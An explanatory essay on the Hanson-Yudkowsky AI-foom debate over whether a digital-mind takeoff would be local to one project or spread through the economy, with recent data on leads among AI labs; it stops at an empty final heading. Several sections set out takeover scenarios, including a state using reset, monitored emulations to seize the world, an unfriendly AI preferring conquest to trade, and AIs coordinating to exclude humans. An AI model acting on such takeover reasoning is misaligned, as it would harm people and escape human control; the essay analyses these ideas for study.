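# Robin Hanson's argument in the AI-foom debate that the gains from digital minds spread through the whole economy

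## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about?

The AI-foom debate is a long exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over what would happen once machines could think as well as people. "Foom" is their word for an AI very quickly improving itself from weak to far more capable than anything else. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which this would happen inside a single project that would outgrow the rest of the world mostly by its own means. Hanson expected an economy-wide takeoff, in which many firms and systems that trade with and copy one another would share a jump in growth.

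In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on safe, or "friendly", AI. MIRI published their exchange as a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky.

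### The exchange

The first posts date from June 2008. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson set aside imagined details of the future and looked at the few times long-run growth had jumped. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June that a machine able to redesign itself would break with that pattern, and Hanson replied the same day. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked what could convince an investor that a company might improve its own tools in private until it was ready to take over the world. It lasted until mid-December. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts; Shulman argued that the first project able to run software copies of its own engineers could get far ahead of everyone else.

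In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Hanson opposed it. In "Debating Yudkowsky", he reported 45 votes for Yudkowsky and 40 for himself before the debate, and 32 and 33 after it. He put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. Both had lost supporters, Hanson seven and Yudkowsky thirteen, so more people ended up undecided.

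Hanson restated his position in 2013 and, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, added a post in 2014. The statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the ebook of the debate in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He said he did not know who was right but found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of it.

### What Hanson granted

A mind that runs as software has digital advantages over a brain. Its owners can copy it, run it faster, edit it, and give it knowledge that another system has learned. Hanson, the sceptic in the debate, accepted all four advantages in some form.

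In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson firmly expected emulations (working software copies of particular human brains, which he also called "bots" in his 2008 posts) to speed up the entire world economy, because they would think faster and could be produced in whatever numbers people needed. He was more guarded about AIs editing themselves. He wrote in 2013 that their ability to change their own design on purpose would be a new factor in the world, but he had already warned in June 2008 that the power to change a design does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully. He also gave more weight to shared knowledge than Yudkowsky did. Hanson expected developers to exchange much of what their systems had learned, while Yudkowsky thought that differences in design would get in the way.

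In his summary of the Jane Street debate, Hanson set aside the benefits of silicon and of self-modifiable code because they are "available to all competing AI teams". They may give AI an advantage over human brains, but they don't by themselves give one AI project an advantage over others. This reply is persuasive as long as rival teams reach the technology at about the same time, an assumption that Shulman's guest post challenged.

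### What they agreed on, and the gap that remained

Early in the main run, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which the two seemed to agree:

- Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserves thought now.
- Feasible routes include emulation and direct hand-coding, in which programmers write the AI themselves, using a few big insights and many little ones.
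- It will more likely than not appear within a century, even if progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
- Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
- Mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
- Long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, but not strongly so.
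- Somebody should be thinking about how to make machine intelligence friendly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over how digital minds would arrive. Hanson guessed that emulation would come first, in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. They differed much more over whether a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a chance of less than 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In his reply, as the ebook prints it, Yudkowsky did not address the 10% figure; he only disclaimed credit for the idea, which he traced to I. J. Good's notion of an "intelligence explosion".

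Hanson's 1% estimate covers only a narrow scenario, not the broader possibility that AI will transform the world or that it might do so dangerously. At Jane Street he said that there was a chance the scenario was real and that someone should be working on it. But he complained that such a dramatic story drew attention away from other disruptive futures he thought more likely.

Hanson attributed the disagreement to the concepts each man relied on. He said that he used concepts economists had tested over decades of studying growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky used concepts he had worked out himself and few others had yet applied. Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI involves causes absent from the historical record, so one has to reason from those causes. Häggström describes a similar split between induction and deduction, with Hanson extending past trends and Yudkowsky combining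 mechanisms to infer things nobody has yet seen.

### The case for a local takeoff

When Yudkowsky did not immediately produce a compact argument, Hanson wrote one for him in "AI Go Foom" (November 2008) and asked whether it was close enough to be worth answering.

The argument starts from the fact that a machine intelligence could rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware. People understand their own brains too poorly to do that and mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts, so the machine is better placed to improve itself. A mind with no fixed limit on its capacity can probably keep improving itself indefinitely, slowly at first and faster as it gets smarter. Other things equal, its intelligence must therefore grow faster than a human brain's, and whatever grows faster eventually overtakes the other, however far behind it starts. If the difference in growth rates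 is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

The argument depends almost entirely on the phrase "large enough". The earlier steps show at most that a self-improving machine would overtake a human brain at some point, not how many days that would take. They also compare the machine with a brain, while the dispute is about a world that may contain many other improving machines.

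Yudkowsky, writing in a hurry in the comments, recast the argument in terms of optimization processes. An optimization process is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, as natural selection does with organisms and engineers do with cars. He held that through nearly all of history, the process doing the improving stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection built better animals but seldom changed how selection works, and human brains built science without changing their own wiring. An AI that redesigns itself would use its output to improve the process that produces it. Yudkowsky said that adding this feedback to curves that fit the past gives a result that is flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

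He later illustrated the feedback with a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same sum every year, so the total after time *t* is *y* = *m*·*t*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the yearly gain is proportional to what has already built up, so *dy/dt* = *m*·*y*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He illustrated the threshold with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons. A tiny difference in *k* can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After ten thousand rounds, a *k* of 0.9994 leaves about a quarter of one per cent of the original number of neutrons, while a *k* of 1.0006 multiplies it roughly four hundred times.

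Yudkowsky thought existing programs were well below the threshold. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) may speed itself up by rewriting itself, but only once. EURISKO, an AI program that could revise some of its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. He expected that programmers would have to keep improving an AI until its own improvements were big enough to lead to others. After that, he thought a moderate pace was very unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He pointed to human evolution, where steady selection produced far more capable minds without an obvious slowdown, in brains only about three times as large as those of a standard primate our size.

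Some simple feedback equations produce neither outcome in the slogan "flat or FOOM". For example, if growth is proportional to the square root of what has accumulated, the total rises steadily, with the square of time. Yudkowsky himself did not think that solving such equations would describe a real self-improving AI. His claim was qualitative, and it depends on the evolutionary record carrying over to a machine that starts near human level and works on its own code.

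Yudkowsky's case for explosive self-improvement also does not establish that it would be local. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he argued that the first cascade could not run through human brains, since nobody can modify those until the AI is already superintelligent. That explains why people would fall behind, but not why other AI projects would, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same post that he had hardly touched on locality yet.

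### How fast, and how local

In that post, dated 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he loosened the claim, writing that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. He reasoned that a processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years, and that nothing about computing makes a human week special. He also allowed for some years of ordinary work before the AI reached its critical point.

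Hanson replied that if the AI became visible one year into a two-year takeoff, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. A takeoff over a weekend needs little secrecy, but one that lasts two years has to stay ahead of rivals the whole time, and perhaps hidden from them.

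The speed of growth is a separate question from whether it is local, meaning concentrated in one place. An economy that doubled every month would grow about four thousandfold in a year, and it could do so without any firm getting far ahead of the others. A single firm might also pull away from the rest of the world slowly, over thirty years. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson objected to the "local" part of the scenario, whereas most people who object to it object to "fast".

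Readers still confuse how fast the change would come with how widely it would spread. In a notice of the free ebook, Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, arguing that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson did claim that the change would be decentralized, but his forecast was gradual only in comparison with a takeover in a week. In June 2008 he had suggested that the changeover to the next growth mode would take a few years at most once it began, and that the world economy would then double every week to month. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, as it did under foraging, farming and industry. His IEEE Spectrum article that month, *Economics Of The Singularity*, put the current doubling time at about 15 years.

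At Jane Street, an audience member asked whether a local outcome would be more likely if AI went more quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Hanson and Yudkowsky both said yes, provided that everything else kept its speed. Hanson added that the speed has to be compared with the pace of the surrounding economy, since a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month.

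How local the gains are also determines what people should prepare for. If one system becomes dominant, its values determine how it treats everyone else, so Yudkowsky wanted to work out those values in advance. If many systems rise together, they need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and Hanson expected those institutions to protect people too. Yudkowsky doubted that they would protect people, since evenly matched AIs might still agree to exclude much slower humans.

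By 7 December, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson was calling locality "the real sticking point". He argued that digital advantages could set off very fast growth, but that no single project would keep the gains. Every serious team would have minds it could copy and speed up. He thought most of an AI's ability would come from its content, the many small facts, skills, routines and habits of attention it holds, and much less from its architecture, the most important and least modular features of its design. Lumpy innovation, progress in a few large steps, would therefore be rare, and improvements would be small and come from many places. Rivals would get them through trade, shared standards and information leaks, the ways competitors learn how a leader did something. The leader might still make trillions more than anyone else, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.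 But transition inequality, the extent to which the first adopters of a new growth mode gain more than everyone else, would stay well short of one project taking over the world.

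## Why would copying and speed enrich many firms and not one?

In "Emulations Go Foom," Hanson (2008) used a story to explain why no single project would keep the gains. The story begins with the first investors in emulation and ends with an economy in which copies do most of the work. He chose emulations because he understood them better than other kinds of machine intelligence, and he left hand-coded AI out of the scenario.

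### From the first emulation to a faster economy

A digital mind that costs more to run than any human earns has little direct use. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought even a 1% chance of success could justify spending a trillion dollars, which implies a benefit to society of at least a hundred trillion. But he doubted anyone with a trillion dollars would believe in the project. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, even though imitators would probably earn more than the pioneers.

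Most of these projects would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually one team would produce a copy that was clearly sane and cooperative. Rivals using another technique would have to retool, but Hanson couldn't think of many ways to emulate a brain, and news of a success would attract enormous investment. He concluded that the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. He based this estimate on his impression that there are few techniques, not on a calculation.

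The leading team would then try shortcuts to make its copy cheaper to run, checking each time that it stayed sane. Hanson expected several tenfold savings to come easily and further ones to be much harder. A few insights would save a lot, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements. Rivals could find these too, so one of them might have a cheap copy before the leading team does.

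The leader would start selling copies once a copy, allowing for its speed, cost well below the wage of some profession whose members were available to scan. Those sales would begin to spread the gains beyond the leader. Hanson admitted that selling makes leaks more likely, but he thought the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would need time to reorganize their work around it, so slower teams could catch up. The seller would also depend on suppliers, marketers and distributors, and part of a winner's gains goes to its suppliers.

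After that, the whole economy speeds up. Owners put their fastest copies to work on better copies and computer chips, and they can make as many workers as they have hardware for. Hanson expected growth to settle at a much faster rate, because people take the easy gains first and the remaining problems are harder.

Hanson didn't expect firms to share the gains equally, as shown by his comparison with industrial Britain and his suggestion of trillions for the leader. He expected much more inequality than computers had caused, but from similar sources, such as competing standards, marketing and regulation. Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, correctly saw that computer tools would help people build better computer tools, yet his team never turned this insight into a commercial success. Hanson made one exception, saying that the leader could not take over the world "in the absence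 of a strong world government or a powerful cartel".

### What widens or narrows a lead

Five days later Hanson posted extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", his 1999 essay. Autarky means self-sufficiency. He argued that futurists keep imagining small groups that make everything they need, such as space colonies or desktop factories that build goods atom by atom, because our ancestors lived in self-sufficient tribes. He thought the idea of a local takeoff made the same mistake, since it requires one small group to keep advancing without everyone else's advances. Small isolated units do get more capable over time, but small connected units stay far ahead because they can use the rest of the world's work.

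In the comments, Yudkowsky predicted that manufacturing would become increasingly automated. Hanson agreed, but said production can be automatic without being local, since each group might automate one stage and ship its output to the next. Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialized machines, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing are probably each well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change. The computer example has aged badly, because anyone who uses a chatbot now sends the hard calculation to a distant data centre, and the chatbot's developer often rents that capacity from another firm. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* measures the computing power that developers rent or use,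 and its unit is a single supplier's chip, Nvidia's H100.

Hanson's trade argument works well against the scenario of an AI that grows alone in a basement, but less well against one where the leader buys from everyone and keeps its best method secret, because that leader is as well connected as its rivals.

How far ahead that leader could get depends on the conditions Hanson listed in "Friendliness Factors" on 16 November. He asked readers to imagine several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and to ask how much better the best firm would be than the rest. The margin grows if the firms start with very unequal resources, if each win helps with the next, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the law stops rivals from sharing. It shrinks if firms need each other's products, if information leaks, or if common standards help rivals use what leaks. More competitors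 bring the second-best firm closer to the best but leave the average firm further behind.

Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added some. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. Hanson wasn't sure what this meant, and he didn't see why AIs would build on their own success more than human teams do with their tools. The list doesn't weight the factors, so it is compatible with either forecast.

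### Could copies of one person form a cartel?

Carl Shulman replied in the comments that copying would create the cartel that Hanson had excluded. A project could scan a few able people who shared an ideology and get millions of expert workers with the same aims. In Shulman's scenario for a national project, a state scans loyal experts, tests their copies exhaustively, and regularly resets them to saved versions so that their aims don't drift. Some copies run military robots and watch the population while others do research very fast, until the state can extend its control to the whole planet.

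Hanson answered that projects seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He added that learning how to change human nature would take time.

The comparison with twins isn't very convincing, because adult twins have had decades of separate experience, while a new copy differs from the original by a few hours, which a reset removes. Two copies might still both want to be in charge, but Shulman's testing and monitoring are meant to catch that. Hanson's point about motives is better, since a firm that sells labour has little reason to hire zealots. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to such a firm. Hanson agreed that one could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin would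 run the project. His answer therefore holds for competing firms but not for a state that takes over the technology early.

In a guest post the same day, Shulman argued that hardware would matter most. Let *s* be a project's knowledge in researcher-years, *h* its computing hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate *ds/dt* = *h*·*e*, and *e* rises with *s*. In the simple case *e* = *c*·*s*, where *c* is a constant, knowledge doubles every ln 2/(*h*·*c*) years, so a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as often. Shulman expected a government to give a project much of its country's server capacity. A private firm might quietly raise money for hardware by having fast copies write music, games and books to sell online.

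Hanson called it a basic economic confusion to think that copying and speed would enrich only one firm. A firm that is good at making copies gains wealth, but everyone else with wealth can invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while others pay retail. Hanson replied that a firm using its own worker gives up the income it could have earned by renting that worker out. If buying from itself gave a firm a great advantage, conglomerates would beat smaller firms, and they usually don't.

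This reply is correct once copies are on the market, because a rival can then hire them at the same price the leader gives up by using them itself. Until then, the rival can't hire them at all. As Shulman pointed out, a firm that alone knows how to make cheap copies gets far more research for each dollar and would risk losing that monopoly by selling them. How much the leader gains therefore depends on how long it waits before selling.

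### Speed against numbers

Yudkowsky complained on 8 December that Hanson treated digital minds as ordinary people who happen to be cheap and numerous. He wrote that ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do what a hundred do in a hundred years, although both groups put in ten thousand researcher-years. Some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones.

Yudkowsky had also built a simple model of researchers who run on the computers they improve. Let *y* be the time the researchers have experienced, and suppose that computer speed grows as *e*^*y*. The researchers then experience time at the rate *dy/dt* = *e*^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at a finite date *C*. He expected the model to hold only for as long as computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially.

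Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster emulations, and that research employers such as Intel weigh a worker's speed against salary and experience. The first point is fair, since "Emulations Go Foom" describes sped-up organizations and even cities. The Intel example shows little, because it concerns differences in weekly working hours, not minds that think a thousand times faster.

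Yudkowsky's model describes a whole civilization, so it supports the claim that growth would be fast but not that it would be local. But speed makes any existing lead more valuable. At a thousand times human speed, three months allow 250 years of thinking. Yudkowsky imagined a state only one day ahead whose emulations, with the help of advanced nanotechnology, reached a million times human speed within hours. At that speed, a day allows about 2,700 years of thinking.

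Whether the first emulations could run that fast depends on which technology arrives last. James Miller, in another guest post, expected the first one to run on hardware worth billions and perhaps take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone would then have years of warning. Hanson agreed that things would go fairly smoothly if scanning and modelling were ready well before computers were cheap. But if the last modelling breakthrough came when computers were already cheap, he wrote, one group "could gain enormous wealth". This concession matters more than the argument about Intel because in that case the year-long lead he described would be dangerous.

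### Would a leader trade or seize?

Shulman and Yudkowsky both thought that a leader with an overwhelming advantage might prefer conquest to commerce. Hanson responded on 29 November in "Total Tech Wars" that people can describe any new technology as a race between enemies, and that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. Emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, but he saw nothing about it except its size that leads to war. He argued that anyone who expected a war had to explain why this technology was different, and added that governments often overestimate the advantage of being first.

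Yudkowsky replied that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead could share its technology and trade, which would be worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, which would be worth 1,000. He expected it to take over. He also described three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody can pull far ahead. In a somewhat steep one, a leader wins only if the competitors refuse to share. In one with cliffs, a single further discovery can let somebody take over even after everyone has shared. Only the somewhat steep landscape allows the self-fulfilling prophecy that Hanson feared, and Yudkowsky thought AI's landscape had cliffs.

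Hanson granted that an AI which sees itself in a total war would fight, but he was still waiting for the argument that there are cliffs. He was right to ask for it, because the two payoffs assume that the AI already has a decisive lead. If success is uncertain and a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, seizing is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the chance has to be slightly above 50%. So the decision depends heavily on what rivals could do to an AI that tried and failed, which depends on how close behind they are. But "Total Tech Wars" doesn't show that the landscape is smooth. It gives good reasons not to start a race, but they would be of little help if Yudkowsky's cliffs exist.

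Even if no AI leads the others, AIs together might leave people behind, which Yudkowsky called a weak point in Hanson's case. He thought coordinating to do this would be trivial for AIs. Hanson replied that it is far from easy to coordinate an extermination while preserving the institutions that keep the peace among AIs. He also asked why anyone should assume AIs would be purely selfish.

This is the weakest of his answers. Shulman had already pointed out that the usual selfish reasons for sparing outsiders, such as trade or taxes, disappear when their labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. He also claimed that most genocides of the previous century had involved robbing and killing an unusually prosperous minority. A society can evidently protect some people's property rights while taking away those of others. These points make an economy-wide takeoff less reassuring, though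 they do not make a local one more likely.

### How long do leads last now?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but large AI models are software that anyone with the files can copy, as emulations would be. Researchers now track how long the models' makers stay ahead.

Leads among released models have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped an index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures track individual models, so some of the turnover may come from companies replacing their own products. But the companies are also close to each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows four of them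 within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. A 25-point gap means the stronger model would win about 54% of the votes.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best models at around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for January to May 2026. Other tests show larger gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make open models look better than they are. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven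 months behind on hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026.

All of these gaps fit Hanson's guess that a leader would be little more than a year ahead. Leaks partly explain why the gaps are small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes researchers changing jobs, gossiping, and rebuilding a rival's method from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method loosely called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this lets a developer get the same results with several times less computing power. Distillation uses what leaks through the product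 itself, a risk Hanson expected sellers to accept.

But Shulman's emphasis on hardware has held up well. Epoch AI doubts that leaks can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Leaders can also copy from followers, and a follower that learns a new method may still need a three-month training run to use it. Export controls also limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, an example of the legal barriers on Hanson's list.

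AI revenue is much less evenly spread than AI capabilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Yet according to the estimate in Epoch AI's list, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. This doesn't count against Hanson's argument, because he had allowed for large profits among the leading firms.

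Hanson's claim that leaders would find sales irresistible is more doubtful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. They are worried about safety, but withholding models for that reason would have a similar economic effect to withholding them for conquest, because rivals couldn't distil the models and customers couldn't hire them. Comparisons of released models also don't show how far ahead the internal ones are.

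At least two companies are in this position, so there is still no single leader. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most computing power could widen their lead over the next few years by running more of the best AIs on their own research, even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

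## Can AI systems share what they learn, or does one big insight win?

Hanson's main doubt was about locality, the idea that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought this depended on whether minds improve mainly through content or through architecture. If developers build their AIs to common standards, sell them to customers, and improve them mostly by adding content, each firm can use much of what the others add. The whole sector might then grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest. If a few discoveries about architecture matter far more than content, a team that makes one of them could build an AI that finds the next one sooner, and could get far ahead before other teams learn how to do the same.

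Hanson thought much of a mind's content is inherited. He said a baby gets raw data and a good architecture, but it also inherits expectations about which patterns matter, and adults spend years telling it things. An AI would likewise have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky thought intelligence was the ability to learn many things, and that this ability depended mostly on architecture, which in turn depended mostly on deep insights. His main example was the Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events depend on which others. A program can use it to revise its beliefs as evidence comes in.

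### Engelbart, Cyc and New York

Hanson opened the main exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and this can happen in a circle, where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools improve quickly together, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth of the world economy much. UberTool planned to continue its own storm until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries.

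The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was Doug Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. His engineers used their own tools to make better ones, as UberTool would, but they didn't overtake anyone. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

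Engelbart's case is good evidence that having the key ideas early isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, since his tools didn't change his engineers' brains or how fast they thought. Yudkowsky thought recursivity largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

Hanson's example from AI was Cyc. Douglas Lenat concluded that his earlier program EURISKO had stopped improving because it had too little knowledge. He and his colleagues spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into Cyc's database by hand. They hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to ask questions and learn by reading. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called this view reasonable and praised the size and integration of the database. He admitted that it held only a small fraction of common sense. But if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects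 to import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc might manage some counting and simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to converse, and that conversation is a real ability. That is a fair objection to the test, but by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong format. The developers of today's leading language models did not build them on Cyc's database.

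In 2010 Hanson compared a mind with a city. One estimate valued the land in and around New York, excluding buildings, at $28 trillion in 2006. Anyone who could make another site equally attractive would earn trillions, yet nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make this possible. New York works because people got many details right, and no one fully understands how they fit together. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. At Jane Street, he imagined a better-planned city in the desert and predicted that few people would move there. Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

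The comparison with New York leaves out one of the digital advantages Hanson had accepted. Nobody can copy the city's residents and their habits into the desert, but a new AI can easily absorb existing content. Yudkowsky expected his AI to do this by downloading what it needed from the internet.

### How many insights would a takeover need?

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's ability and so helps it find the next. Together they multiply its ability by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough for a takeover. Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", he guessed that a takeover would require growth by a factor of more than 10^20. He gave this as sixty doublings, though it is closer to 66. If only twenty insights produced that growth, each would have to make the AI ten times as able.

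Hanson measured ability by something like economic output. The world has on the order of ten billion people, so he reasoned that an AI able to take it over would need about ten billion times the ability of one person. He also assumed the AI would start with far less ability than one person.

Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected an AI that had reached its critical point to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and to improve further afterwards. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the same gain as from Hanson's twenty insights. Hanson dismissed twenty insights as far too few, but by Yudkowsky's figures they would be enough to take the AI to advanced nanotechnology.

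Hanson's estimate treats the abilities of separate people as if they added up. Yudkowsky denied that they do, noting that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. Neither man had measured how much a single insight adds. Yudkowsky pointed to visible flaws in human thinking and guessed that correcting them would make the mental part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right that we can't tell from the brain's flaws how easy it will be to find remedies.

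### Why Yudkowsky thought AIs could not trade thoughts

Even if content matters most, it spreads only if one system can use what another has learned. Yudkowsky doubted that systems could do this. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he observed that nobody writing a new AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. A chess programmer could get a database of old games, but the program still had to learn from them.

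He gave the example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same code. They could work out a shared language by looking at the same things together, but that takes effort, and far more if their designs differ. Cheap computing makes trading what they have learned even less attractive, because it becomes easier to share the examples and let each AI learn on its own.

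Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in an AI's code. A change that helps one design may be useless in another, so an AI would keep most of the benefit of its own discoveries. He allowed two exceptions. Developers might design a family of AIs to exchange content, and very sophisticated AIs might understand each other's algorithms well enough to trade them. But AIs that sophisticated could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then.

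Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of forms and then converges. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, for example. As standards settle, firms compete over small variations, and those who stick with odd designs tend to lose. He thought academic AI looked fragmented because researchers gain more from writing papers than from making compatible systems. At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among themselves, and asked whether Hanson expected the field to look very different in fifty years. Hanson again used cars as his example, saying that the first inventors didn't have to match their designs to any filling station but a car industry does.

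### Chimpanzees and the Jane Street debate

Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters more than content was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as we do, in different sizes. They also have content we lack, such as skill at fishing ants out of a nest with a branch, but it doesn't make them better than people at any branch of science. In his view, a modest change in architecture had mattered more than any amount of content, and it let humans produce in hours the kind of content that had taken evolution millions of years.

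Hanson agreed that something important had changed, but thought the change was the ability to pass on culture. Language lets people accumulate what others have learned. He argued that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of the abilities that support it, so a small difference in brains could have a very large one-time effect. He also said chimpanzees might do many simple jobs in our society if they would take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson answered only that laboratories have roles that don't need much intelligence.

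That answer avoids the question, but Hanson's account of culture is still plausible, and it makes the analogy with humans and chimpanzees less useful to Yudkowsky. A rival AI laboratory can often copy a new design once it learns of it, which chimpanzees couldn't do with what humans had. And if humans' great advantage was the ability to absorb culture, every AI that can read already has much of that advantage.

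The two men then argued about how many such steps remain. Yudkowsky guessed, from his reading in cognitive science, that researchers needed about ten more insights to understand intelligence, and probably not as many as a hundred. He thought one or two might be enough to put a project far ahead. Hanson asked why a machine in one basement would have those insights when people in other basements had the same computers. Yudkowsky wanted to separate the question of whether a much better design exists from the question of whether one team gets it first. Late in the debate, an audience member suggested that a single key idea might leak more easily than a huge database of connected knowledge. Hanson replied that if each team has thirty insights the others lack, none gains much overall, but if only one insight matters, one team is more likely to have it for a time while the others don't.

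So lumpy innovation can create a lead, but it doesn't ensure that the lead lasts. Yudkowsky thought that firms could keep secrets if they paid enough, and mentioned the US National Security Agency. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies accept that departing employees will take ideas with them because they also benefit from ideas that leak from other companies.

### Hanson's later case against big lumps

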